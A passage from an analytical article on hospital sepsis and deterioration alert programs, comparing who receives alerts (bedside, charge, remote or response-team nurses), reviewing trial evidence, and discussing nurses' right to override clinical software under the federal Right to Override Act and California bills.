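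Something like this happened in SCREEN. At admission, 11.8% of patients in the screened group had a COVID-19 diagnosis, compared with 5.2% of the other patients, and 22.7% had weakened immune systems, compared with 15.8%. The hospitals also turned some wards into intensive care units and set others aside for COVID-19 patients. The researchers excluded the converted wards for as long as they served as intensive care units, and the analysis plan included an adjustment for the COVID-19 wards.

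The adjusted result is therefore the right one to look at, but it depends on how well a statistical model separated the effect of the alert from everything else that changed in those 22 months. The estimate would understate the alert's benefit if the model adjusted too little for how sick the later patients were, and overstate it if the model didn't fully account for hospitals getting better at treating COVID-19.

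### The critics

The physician Adam Cifu argues in Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* that the trial should not change what hospitals do. He points to the nearly equal crude death rates and calls the benefit minuscule, equivalent to saving one patient in 1,000. But the crude death rate was slightly higher with screening, as one reader replied, and the crude difference means little in this kind of trial. Critical Care Reviews calculates from the adjusted estimate that screening avoids one death for every 206 patients screened, with an interval from 140 to 425, which, if right, is a large benefit for a pop-up and a message.

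Cifu also objects that the researchers counted only deaths in the hospital. A patient who went home on day 10 and died on day 20 counted as alive. Since patients with the visible alert had slightly shorter stays, this could have made the alert look slightly more effective than it was. Another reader thought it unlikely that all the patients saved in the hospital would die soon after leaving. That seems fair, but following patients after discharge would have settled the question.

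It is harder to explain how the alert could have saved so many people. The researchers planned the trial assuming that it could help only patients who had an alert. If so, avoiding one death per 206 patients overall means avoiding about 3.3 deaths for every 100 patients with an alert. Only about eight in 100 such patients died in the year before the trial, so mortality among them would have had to fall by around 40%. That is a lot to expect when eight more patients in 100 received fluids and four more had lactate tests, with no clear increase in early antibiotics.

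Some of the benefit may have come in ways these measures don't capture. Over the whole ward stay, 80.8% of patients with a visible alert got new antibiotics, compared with 72.2% of those with a hidden one, and more had blood cultures. The researchers suggest that nurses and doctors may have communicated better after an alert. They also found lower mortality in patients without a documented infection, which they take as a sign that the alert helped people who were deteriorating for other reasons. But it could also mean that something other than sepsis screening lowered mortality. One of Cifu's readers wrote that outcomes also seemed to improve in patients who never had an alert. If that is correct, better training or an incomplete adjustment for time is a more likely explanation than the alert or a message to the charge nurse.

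Three outcomes got worse. Code blue calls, which summon a resuscitation team, became more common, as did *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic use. More patients started kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis. Cifu sees these as signs of overtreatment. The researchers say that the rise in code blue calls may not reflect more cardiac arrests, and that changes in antibiotic use might explain the kidney and *C. difficile* results.

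The kidney result has had too little attention. The adjusted ratio, applied to the comparison group's 3.6% rate, implies that about one additional patient started kidney replacement therapy for every 145 screened, which is more than the number of deaths avoided. COVID-19 can damage the kidneys, so the pandemic might explain some of this increase. But a reader who accepts that the model removed the pandemic's effect on deaths can't easily dismiss its estimate for kidneys.

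These results suggest that how the charge nurse responds to an escalated alert matters. If the alert was false, repeating the vital signs is unlikely to harm the patient, but pressing a reluctant doctor to start antibiotics might.

### What the charge nurse added

Even if the alert did reduce mortality, nobody can tell how much the message to the charge nurse contributed. When a ward switched over, its staff got the pop-ups, the charge nurse's app, training, dashboards and regular feedback all at once. Arabi and colleagues define the intervention as the alert system plus "training, feedback, and audit". A sepsis awareness campaign also ran in all five hospitals from the start, but it is less likely to explain a difference between wards in the same month because it reached the comparison wards too.

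The message to the charge nurse could have been important if it led her or him to go to the patient, remind a busy colleague or page the doctor again. It could also have been useless if the bedside nurse had already called and the charge nurse had nothing to add. The protocol includes no measure of what charge nurses did, and no later analysis appears to have isolated their effect.

Researchers could test the effect of messaging the charge nurse by giving every ward the same alert, training and dashboard, and randomizing only whether the message is sent. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* trial comes closer to this design. It randomly assigned patients to four groups to compare alerts to nurses, alerts to prescribing clinicians, and alerts to both. The trial can help show who should be alerted first, although its registration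 doesn't mention charge nurses.

To test delayed notice, researchers would have to randomize what happens after a physician answers "no". The charge nurse would hear at once on some wards, and on others only if 30 minutes passed without a new set of readings. On the rest, the alert would simply stay off for 12 hours, as it did in SCREEN.

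## Alerts that go past the bedside nurse

Bedside nurses in the SCREEN trial left many alerts unacknowledged. Some hospitals rely less on the bedside nurse and send the alert to other people. At Duke, Kaiser Permanente and WellSpan, nurses who aren't looking after the patient screen the alerts and decide whom to call. At Penn and RWJBarnabas, the software contacted a response team directly. A bedside nurse in these hospitals can't override an alert alone, because a colleague already knows about it. The nurse may still disagree with the colleague who calls or comes to the bedside, and the hospitals differ in how much weight they give that disagreement.

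### Duke: a nurse phones the emergency department

Duke University Hospital had already tried alerting frontline nurses with an automated version of the NEWS score. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, this did not reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care, and it gave the nurses alarm fatigue. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports that the nurses largely ignored the score.

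Duke's designers therefore chose to send Sepsis Watch alerts to nurses on the rapid response team, who already move around the hospital seeing patients who are getting worse. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) explain in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that "alert-fatigued frontline staff" seemed the wrong people to receive the alerts. The system went live in the hospital's emergency department in November 2018.

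A deep learning model updates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis every hour, and a separate program checks every five minutes whether the patient already meets the criteria for it. On a phone or tablet, the response-team nurse sees a black card for each patient who meets the criteria and a red card for each patient at high risk. The nurse phones the emergency physician about every patient with a card. A patient goes on the treatment list only after the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible, reviews and confirms the case. The list tracks whether the team has completed the treatment steps due within three and six hours. Emergency department staff carry out all the tests and treatment.

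The first version of Sepsis Watch had a snooze setting that hid a patient from the screen for 12 hours. The designers removed it, and patients who need no further evaluation now move to a "screened" list where the nurse can still see them. As long as someone keeps checking that list, a patient who gets worse after screening is less likely to go unnoticed than one whose alerts a physician had silenced in SCREEN.

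The phone call is difficult for the nurse, who may be on another floor, while the physician may have just examined the patient, has the final say, and didn't ask for the call. Duke's clinical leaders also accepted a model that was harder to interpret because it was more accurate, so the nurse can read out the abnormal results but may not be able to explain why the model rates the patient's risk so high.

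Sendak and colleagues report that Duke had to put substantial effort into building trust and defining roles. They avoided the term "code sepsis" because, unlike in a stroke or heart attack, no specialized team would come and share the patient's care. This suggests they expected physicians to resist anything that looked like a takeover. The paper doesn't show what persuades a doubtful physician. To find out, a hospital would have to record how often physicians disagreed with the caller and what happened to those patients. The paper describes how Duke built the system and planned to evaluate it, so it isn't evidence that patients did better.

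Duke has since launched a second model, which predicts any kind of deterioration on step-down units, where patients need closer monitoring than on a regular ward. At the main hospital it pages the charge nurse of the response team (not of a ward) 8.7 times a day, the institute reported in April 2026. The 3,966 pages since the launch in May 2025 average about 12 a day, so the rate has presumably fallen, perhaps because the team lengthened the pause after each page from four hours to six. The page gives the patient's record number, bed and risk level but no reason for the warning, though Duke plans to add some clinical detail.

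Its hospital in Raleigh handles the same pages differently. A nurse reads the chart and then goes to see the patient. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team and confers with the attending physician. If there is only some concern, the nurse tells the bedside nurse and the doctor on first call. The conversation should be easier because the caller has seen the patient too.

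### Kaiser Permanente: screening from outside the hospital

Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor runs in 21 hospitals in Northern California. Every hour it estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Like Duke's newer model, it isn't specific to sepsis. It sends an alert if the risk is 8% or more, a threshold that catches about half of the patients who deteriorate and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

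In the two pilot hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on their dashboards. When Kaiser extended the program, it took the scores off those screens and put a team of remote nurses in between, according to Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* Kaiser Permanente's *Nursing Annual 2017 new knowledge innovations and improvements* (2018) describes them as critical care nurses with a master's degree or higher. An alert now goes through several people:

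1. A remote nurse reviews the patient's chart.
2. The remote nurse calls the rapid response nurse at the hospital.
3. The response nurse carries out a structured assessment and contacts the patient's physician.
4. The physician decides whether to start a rescue plan, which can include a move to intensive care, or to ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.
5. The remote nurse keeps checking the record to see that staff follow the program's standards.

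The response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients. Kaiser Permanente reports that the program handles more than 16,000 alerts a year, which is about two a day for each hospital. A response nurse should find it much easier to respond immediately than a ward charge nurse, who may have patients as well as a ward to run.

Escobar and his colleagues studied the rollout at the other 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. They randomized the order of the first three and chose the order of the other 16 for practical reasons. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert but the program wasn't yet running. Some of the comparison patients came from the year before the first launch.

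Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients in the program had died, compared with 20.4% of the comparison group. After adjustment for severity of illness, differences between hospitals and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% interval 10% to 22%). Patients were also less likely to go to intensive care, and survivors went home sooner. The researchers estimated that the program prevented three deaths per 1,000 patients admitted to the wards. The effect was large, but smaller than the 32% and 46% reductions in the odds of death advertised in the nursing annual, which covered a smaller study.

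The cause of these results is hard to identify. Escobar's team looked for differences in treatment, in how often staff took vital signs and in patients' instructions about resuscitation, and found none that were clinically significant. They did find fewer deaths without a referral for palliative care, but that is a change in how people die. They acknowledge that a broader change in hospital culture could explain the results. They had also designed the study around 90-day mortality and switched to 30 days because people inside Kaiser wanted an answer sooner.

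So the study supports the program as a whole. It can't show that having a remote nurse screen alerts is better than sending the same alerts straight to the ward, because no hospital in the comparison sent them directly.

### The nurse who has to check

Kaiser Permanente (2020) said that off-site nurses curate the alerts "so bedside caregivers do not get unnecessary interruptions". But in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse and rapid response team member at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the central monitoring team's alerts are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously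 monitors the systems.

Both accounts could be true, because a nurse may be free to decide what to do about a patient but still have to make the visit. For an experienced nurse who is sure that the patient is fine, that requirement is a real loss of autonomy. The obvious defense of the policy is that the nurse can be wrong, and an unnecessary visit does less harm than missing a patient who needs care.

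Mitchell's figure is one person's estimate, and it would be a good result for a sepsis alert, since three-quarters or more of those are often false. The alert goes off at a risk of 8%, so more than nine in ten patients at that threshold won't die or go to intensive care in the next 12 hours. Mitchell may be counting an alert as false if the patient looked well when somebody arrived. Some of those patients would have become worse later, and some alerts only look false because the team treated the patient in time. But a trained nurse has already reviewed the alerts he describes, and staff might expect that review to remove more of the false ones.

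Escobar's study is somewhat reassuring about the patients left waiting. Among ward patients who never triggered an alert, mortality was about the same with the program as without it (adjusted ratio 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02), and discharges were only slightly slower. But Mitchell was talking about patients who were already flagged. Their mortality fell on average, though a few of them may still have suffered because a nurse was busy with another patient's false alarm.

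### WellSpan: a nurse who keeps watching

WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, started with response nurses on site. AHRQ's *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023) reports that the sepsis figures improved at first, then slipped as the nurses took on other duties. The same could happen when alerts go to a charge nurse, since most of a charge nurse's work is something other than responding to alerts.

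WellSpan replaced them with a small Central Alerts Team of remote nurses who have emergency or critical care experience and cover all its hospitals day and night. WellSpan says this takes fewer than half the staff of on-site teams. When vital signs and lab results meet the sepsis rule, the alert goes to an available nurse, who reviews the patient's information, contacts the patient's physician or nurse by secure message or phone, and recommends a response. The team also adjusts the rule. For example, it turned off alerts for the period immediately after surgery, when normal recovery can look like sepsis.

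The remote nurse then keeps watching the record to see whether the ward has responded and done the recommended tests and treatment on time. Suppose Mrs. Ames's alert had gone to this team at 14:00. The remote nurse would have seen the breathing rate of 24 and the pressure of 98, but not the walk down the corridor. The bedside nurse would have answered "just walked, will repeat". At 14:34, the remote nurse could have noticed there were still no new readings and asked again.

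This resembles delayed notice after an override, except that a person sets the delay instead of a timer. That person can read the nurse's explanation and allow 20 more minutes, or none. The drawback is that the second person knows about the alert from the start, so the bedside nurse never gets to settle the matter alone.

In the last 12 months of a 28-month study at four hospitals, the median monthly mortality for patients with sepsis was 5.29%, compared with an expected 7.75%. Staff completed the recommended treatment steps for about 90% of patients, up from about 50%. Response times had been more than an hour and fell by 12 to 15 minutes. The team attributed 64% of the fall in mortality to the better treatment.

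These figures are weaker evidence than Kaiser's because the expected rate comes from a model and AHRQ describes no comparison hospitals without the program. The number of sepsis diagnoses didn't change, so WellSpan probably didn't lower its death rate just by diagnosing milder cases.

WellSpan also trains its remote nurses in communication and recommends that they meet ward staff in person to build trust, much as Duke found it had to. But WellSpan's program, unlike SCREEN's dashboard, includes reports on individual performance. A nurse who knows that a weekly report will include her response times may find it hard to treat the remote nurse's message as friendly advice.

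### Penn: everyone at the bedside in 30 minutes

The University of Pennsylvania's health system tried a more forceful approach in September 2012, which Umscheid, Betesh and colleagues describe in *Development, Implementation, and Impact of an Automated Early Warning and Response System*. The system checked ward patients against six criteria, such as a fast heart rate or a high lactate level. If a patient met four at once, the software paged the covering clinician (usually an intern) and a rapid response coordinator, and the bedside nurse got a pop-up. All three had to evaluate the patient together at the bedside within 30 minutes. The coordinator then recorded whether everyone had come, what had probably caused the alert, and whether the team had changed the patient's care.

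The whole team was at the bedside in time for more than 90% of alerts, a much better response than West Middlesex or SCREEN got. But almost half the time, the team concluded that the patient had no critical illness. In just over a third of cases, they thought the patient had sepsis, and in more than 90% of those they said they already knew. On those figures, at most about one alert in 25 revealed sepsis that the team had missed.

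The researchers compared 595 patients who triggered a silent version of the alert in the summer of 2012 with 545 who triggered the live one in the same months of 2013. Orders for antibiotics within three hours rose from 13% to 23% of patients, and orders for lactate tests from 10% to 23%. Patients also moved to intensive care sooner. Deaths fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

It's odd that teams who said they already knew about the sepsis still ordered so much more. Perhaps some knew but hadn't yet acted, and having to stand at the bedside with two colleagues prompted them to. Others may have only believed afterwards that they had known, as people tend to do. Some of the extra antibiotics may also have gone to patients who didn't need them.

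Penn kept the number of visits down by allowing only one alert per hospital stay. Its three hospitals had 545 alerts in three months, or about two a day each, similar to Kaiser's hospitals, but each alert interrupted three people. The limit also meant that the software could not send a second alert if a patient got worse. If the team had visited Mrs. Ames at 14:10, while she was still chatting normally, they could have decided that she was fine. The software would then not have sent another alert when her blood pressure fell to 92 half an hour later, or at any time before she went home.

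### RWJBarnabas: a text to the response team

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a model built into Epic's records that scores a patient's risk from 0 to 100. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that a score of 60 or more triggers a text message to the rapid response team giving the main reason for the alert. The hospitals chose to alert the team instead of the bedside nurse and the attending physician to avoid delays and to spare the nurse and physician extra work.

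In July 2026, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced the results of a study that Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues had published in *NEJM AI*. It covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Mortality fell from 23.1% before the system to 18.6% after it, and the risk-adjusted odds of death were 18% lower. The response team was activated in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

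The unadjusted figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, and about a quarter of that apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. The text messages may not account for all of the rest, because the hospitals also trained staff and displayed alerts in the record, and the researchers credit the combination. RWJBarnabas was finishing a switch to Epic's records in 2024, so some staff may still have been learning to use them. The announcement gives no dates for the two groups, which matters because hospital mortality changed substantially during and after the pandemic. If training led nurses to chart more carefully, more patients with milder illness might also have reached a score of 60, which would lower the death rate in the high-risk group even if no additional patients survived.

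The size of the effect is another reason for caution. An 18% fall in the odds of death is about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, with about 12 more team activations. If the extra activations caused the whole fall, roughly one in four would have had to prevent a death. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway could explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

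A randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues (2014) found less benefit than the Kaiser study. As Escobar summarizes it, patients whose alerts reached clinicians had shorter stays but were just as likely to die in the hospital or go to intensive care. The trial was much smaller, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

The New Jersey figures also show that notifying a response team doesn't guarantee a formal response, since most high-risk stays had no recorded activation even with automatic notices. Some team members may have read the chart, phoned the ward and decided that no visit was needed, and others may have visited without recording an activation. Either way, the team had the discretion the bedside nurse would have had if the alert had gone to the ward.

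### What the bedside nurse still decides

| Program | First to get the alert | What happens next | What the bedside nurse can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, Sepsis Watch | Response-team nurse | A call to the emergency physician | Nothing about whether the physician hears |
| Kaiser | Remote nurse | An assessment by the response nurse | Not whether somebody checks the patient |
| WellSpan | Remote nurse | A message to the ward, then follow-up | How to answer, if the message goes to the nurse |
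| Penn | Intern, bedside nurse and coordinator | A joint visit within 30 minutes | One voice among three |
| RWJBarnabas | Response team | The team assesses the patient | Nothing about whether the team hears |

All of these programs involve somebody else without the bedside nurse's permission. In that respect, they leave the nurse less freedom than TREWS and COMPOSER do. They also leave less freedom than a delayed notice would, since Mrs. Ames's nurse could still cancel the notice.

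Emergency nurses at Duke benefit from being bypassed, because they aren't expected to read every warning and can't be blamed for misjudging an alert they were never asked to judge. Bedside nurses can keep more of a role if the remote nurse calls them directly. Fletcher, Stadler and colleagues (2023) studied a 700-bed academic hospital where remote nurses did this and bedside staff could also see the scores, so both nurses on the call could discuss the same score.

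The programs reduce interruptions only if somebody screens out alerts. If the remote nurse passes on nearly everything, the ward gets almost as many interruptions as before, and each one comes with a phone call. Penn did no screening, so all three people had to come even when the bedside nurse could have explained the readings in a sentence. A remote team can also review only a limited number of alerts.

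A second opinion comes fastest when the software contacts someone who is free to go to the patient. Penn's teams usually arrived within half an hour, which is when the charge nurse on Mrs. Ames's ward would first hear about her. A remote nurse can look at the chart even sooner, but would be judging the same data that set off the alert, and the bedside nurse knows more about a patient who has just walked the corridor.

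Optional review protects clinicians' discretion but leaves many patients unreviewed. In a one-year trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, clinicians could choose whether to review a patient after an alert. They reassessed or treated 48.4% of the 2,906 patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of that group, compared with 2.07% of the other patients. But clinicians chose which patients to review, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one between quick and slow answers to TREWS.

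Better evidence for keeping the ward involved comes from a hospital that used the same Epic index as RWJBarnabas but sent the alerts to the patient's own nurses and physicians, who followed a shared plan. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, since the two groups should be nearly alike except for the alert. Among 9,938 patients, the alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in the share who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest, according to JAMA's summary.

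In New Jersey, more rapid response calls were part of the plan, while this hospital counted them as a bad outcome. Its nurses and physicians may have treated patients early enough that they didn't need the rapid response team. They may also have discussed the problem and decided not to call, which would improve the hospital's result whether or not it helped the patient. Still, the result suggests that an alert may be useful without leaving the ward.

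A hospital could also combine these approaches by letting the bedside nurse answer first and sending the delayed message to a remote nurse instead of the charge nurse. The remote nurse would have more time to follow up and wouldn't assign the next day's patients, but someone on the ward would still have to go and look at Mrs. Ames.

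## Disagreeing with an alert: a Nevada nurse and the override bills

Delayed notice relies on the charge nurse to check whether an override was right. But a charge nurse can also agree with the alert and press the bedside nurse to follow it. Adam Hart, who has worked as a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years, says this happened to him. Lawmakers in Congress and California have tried to protect clinicians in his position, and the federal bill might also prohibit the message that delayed notice depends on.

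### A sepsis flag and a dialysis catheter

Hart told Scientific American that the dispute happened a few years ago, while he was helping out in the emergency department. An elderly woman had arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

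When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Fluids can raise blood pressure in sepsis, but a patient with failing kidneys may not be able to get rid of them, and they can end up in the lungs. Hart warned the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. He refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

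The magazine gives only Hart's side. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss individual cases but said the hospital uses AI to support its staff's judgment, not to replace it. The article doesn't report whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared, so it can't show that the fluids would have harmed her. Still, the physician's decision suggests that Hart's objection was reasonable.

Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert. He wasn't necessarily disputing the alert, since sepsis could well have caused the low blood pressure. A nurse can't record that kind of disagreement in software that offers only "sepsis" and "not sepsis" as answers.

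### When the charge nurse sides with the alert

Suppose Mrs. Ames were on dialysis and her nurse had withheld fluids for Hart's reason. At 14:34, the charge nurse would learn that the nurse had overridden a sepsis alert. If the charge nurse trusted the alert more than the nurse, the half-hour delay would only have postponed their argument.

A charge nurse has some reasons to lean that way. The bedside nurse has examined the patient and the charge nurse may not have. The protocol is also safer for the charge nurse personally. If they let the override stand and the patient dies, the record will show that they knew about it. If they insist on the protocol and the treatment harms the patient, they can say they followed hospital policy. None of this requires bad faith, and Scientific American's account doesn't allege any. But nobody appears to have studied how often charge nurses enforce alerts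 over a bedside nurse's objection, so the only evidence is one disputed case.

The cancel condition could increase the pressure on the nurse. If only fluids or antibiotics stopped the timer, a nurse in Hart's position could stop it only by giving a treatment he thought was dangerous or getting someone to order a different one. New vital signs are a better condition, but they wouldn't have settled this dispute, because both nurses already knew the woman's blood pressure was low.

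A physician settled the disagreement by ordering dopamine instead, which neither nurse had the authority to do. But the physician got involved only by chance. Going up the nursing chain of command might have brought in a nurse manager, who couldn't have ordered dopamine either. When a nurse objects to a treatment, the charge nurse's most useful response is to get a physician to the bedside quickly, whether the charge nurse hears about the override immediately or half an hour later.

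### How free nurses are to override

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told a Senate hearing in October 2025 that some nurses can't override clinical software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away". He also said that some health care workers had been punished for disagreeing with an algorithm. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported the remarks, but its article doesn't name a hospital, so the claims are hard to check. Such a rule would give the supervisor a veto, which would restrict nurses much more than notifying a charge nurse after an override has taken effect.

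Liz Ortega, who chairs the California Assembly's labor committee, describes similar complaints in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*. She says nurses told her that their bosses expected them to follow the software's output. She calls this a "double bind" because workers can be blamed for following bad advice and risk retaliation for overriding it.

These are secondhand accounts from politicians promoting bills, so they can't show how common the problem is. The hospital programs described earlier also put some limits on nurses. Nurses in the SCREEN trial had no way to answer that a patient didn't have sepsis, and a Kaiser nurse says bedside staff must evaluate every alert. But those rules require a nurse to call someone or check a patient, which is a smaller demand than giving a treatment the nurse believes is harmful.

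Nurses may have more influence before a hospital adopts a system. In 2023, UC Davis Health tested a chest sensor called BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and often turned up nothing. The union's contract allowed her to request a formal discussion with managers before the launch, and nurses wanted to know how quickly they would have to respond to alerts. Beebe says they got few clear answers and that managers saw their questions as resistance to technology. The hospital stopped using the sensor after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients sooner than the device did, while UC Davis says only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

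Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told the magazine to "believe the nurse" if a doctor and a nurse disagree about an AI tool.

Unions and employers both say that clinicians should make the decisions. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, the president of the California Nurses Association, says that nurses catch errors every day and that hospital corporations want machines to overrule them. California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition of hospitals, physicians and other health care groups, says that clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility", but also objects to letting a worker override software "without review or supervision". Those two positions are consistent if the hospital lets the clinician decide and reviews the decision afterward, so the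 dispute is over what that review may lead to.

### The Right to Override Act

Markey introduced the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S. 2997, with Senator Richard Blumenthal on October 9, 2025. It defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the output of clinical decision software. Not responding to an alert probably wouldn't count, because it involves no decision. A nurse who calls a doctor about a patient the software rates as low risk would probably be overriding it. The bill covers software based on clinical guidelines as well as models trained on data, so it would apply to a simple qSOFA alert.

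Hospitals would need a policy that lets professionals override the software "in a timely manner" when they judge it appropriate for the patient. Making a nurse find a supervisor three floors away before overriding would probably violate that, but notifying a charge nurse who has no veto, immediately or after a delay, probably wouldn't. The test is the professional's judgment "at the time of the override", so Mrs. Ames's nurse could rely on what was known at 14:04, even though the patient was worse by 14:38.

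It is less clear whether the bill would have protected Hart. He plainly decided contrary to the system's output if it recommended fluids, but he may not have if the output was only "possible sepsis". His best argument might be a separate clause that bars a hospital from substituting the software's output for a professional's independent judgment. The charge nurse's instruction, as Hart describes it, comes close to doing that.

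Employers could not punish a professional for an override that met the bill's requirements. Prohibited punishments include dismissal, a poor performance review, a retaliatory investigation and a more burdensome schedule. The bill also prohibits anything else that leaves the professional materially worse off, which might cover a charge nurse giving someone the "bum assignments" mentioned in the Oakwood decision. A nurse who dismissed alerts without looking at any patients would have a weaker claim, because the bill protects overrides that rest on professional judgment.

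A professional who suffered retaliation could sue for up to three times their losses, plus statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 per violation. The Labor Department could also fine the employer up to $76,987, or ten times that for repeat violations. But the bill would not protect anyone from a malpractice or negligence claim over care they provided by overriding the software.

Each hospital that uses such software would also need a staff committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members from any union that represents the staff. The committee would advise on policies, meet at least once a quarter and report its findings, which the hospital would have to review. It could examine how often charge nurses had pushed staff to comply with an alert, or ask for a different timer, but the hospital would not have to follow its advice. Beebe had to use her union contract to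 get a discussion at UC Davis, and many nurses have no such contract.

LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill-tracking page, listed three Democratic sponsors and no Republicans. As of late August 2026, the page showed no action since the Senate referred the bill to its health committee on the day Markey introduced it. The bill will lapse if it isn't law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, though a senator could reintroduce it in the next one.

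### Would the message to the charge nurse be legal?

The part of the bill most relevant to delayed notice, Section 101(a)(1)(D), would require each hospital to have a policy that prohibits sharing "override data" on a specific professional, or on a group whose members' identities someone could reasonably infer. Override data means any data on whether people followed the software or deviated from it, including audit logs, so a record showing that a nurse accepted every alert would also count.

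If the message about Mrs. Ames named her nurse, it would clearly contain override data on a specific professional. Leaving out the name might not change that, because the charge nurse assigned the patients that day and would know who was caring for Mrs. Ames. The words about reasonably inferring someone's identity appear only in the clause on groups, so a hospital could argue that an unnamed individual isn't covered. But it would be strange for the bill to protect a group of two nurses better than one nurse.

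It is harder to tell whether sending the message would count as "sharing", because the bill doesn't specify with whom sharing is prohibited. Read broadly, the clause covers anyone other than the nurse, including the charge nurse and perhaps the doctor who takes over the patient's care. The bill's two exceptions give this reading some support. One allows a hospital to tell a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision made in the patient's care. The other covers civil, criminal and administrative actions involving malpractice, negligence or a violation of law. If the drafters thought they needed an exception for talking to the patient, they may have meant the ban to be broad, and they wrote no exception for colleagues treating the same patient.

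The broad reading would disrupt a lot of ordinary care. A nurse going off shift routinely tells the next nurse which alerts came up and how they responded, and the sponsors probably didn't want to prohibit that. Since the bill's stated purpose is to protect independent judgment, a court might conclude that the ban covers only sharing that could be used against the professional, such as reports to managers or to another employer.

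Even that narrower reading might not settle the matter, because some charge nurses are managers. In Oakwood, the labor board found that the twelve permanent charge nurses were supervisors. If the ban covered sharing with supervisors, the same message might be legal on a ward where staff take turns as charge nurse and illegal on one with a permanent charge nurse.

The clause would be a bigger problem for other programs. Giving managers WellSpan's reports on individual performance, or the skills dashboard that Singh and colleagues propose, is close to what the clause seems designed to stop. Hospitals could still review the software's performance, which the bill expressly allows, and publish override rates for groups large enough that individuals can't be identified.

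A hospital could try to avoid the problem by sending the charge nurse only the patient's readings and the fact that nobody had repeated them. If the same message also went out for unanswered alerts, the charge nurse couldn't tell from it whether anyone had overridden an alert. But leaving out the nurse's reason to protect their privacy could make the charge nurse more likely to overrule their judgment. "Just walked, will repeat" helps a charge nurse judge how worried to be, and "on dialysis, fluids may be dangerous" could stop a charge nurse from insisting on fluids.

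The bill would let the health secretary issue regulations, which could settle the question by exempting messages that a colleague needs to treat the patient. The exemption would need to limit later use of those messages, or a hospital could save them for the nurse's next performance review. A nurse could complain to the Department of Health and Human Services about a breach of the sharing rule alone, but the bill would allow private lawsuits only for retaliation.

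### California signs one bill and vetoes another

California's legislature passed two bills on the subject in 2026, both sponsored by the California Nurses Association. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575 by his September 30 deadline.

*California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Azra Bihorac, Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's independent judgment when decision software informs care. The law also bars AI from independently performing work legally reserved for licensed professionals and extends medical confidentiality rules to health care chatbots. A hospital might present delayed notice as a reasonable step, since it lets the override stand. The hospital would find it harder to defend a charge nurse who told a colleague to ignore a clinical objection because of an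 alert.

The final text of AB 2575, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against someone providing direct patient care "based solely on" their override of, or reliance on, decision software. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to accept the software's output or not override it.

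That last provision would have mattered in a case like Hart's. A hospital could say it disciplined a nurse for breaking its sepsis protocol, and the nurse could answer that the protocol simply required staff to defer to the AI. The outcome might depend on whether the protocol let a nurse withhold fluids for a clinical reason.

The table compares the federal bill with the final version of AB 2575.

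| | S. 2997 | AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules such as qSOFA | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Punishment for an override | Barred if it is because of the override | Barred if it is solely because of the override |
| Punishment for relying on the software | No specific protection | Barred if it is solely because of the reliance |
| Sharing data on who overrode | Barred, with two exceptions | No rule |
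| Staff committee | Required | Not required |

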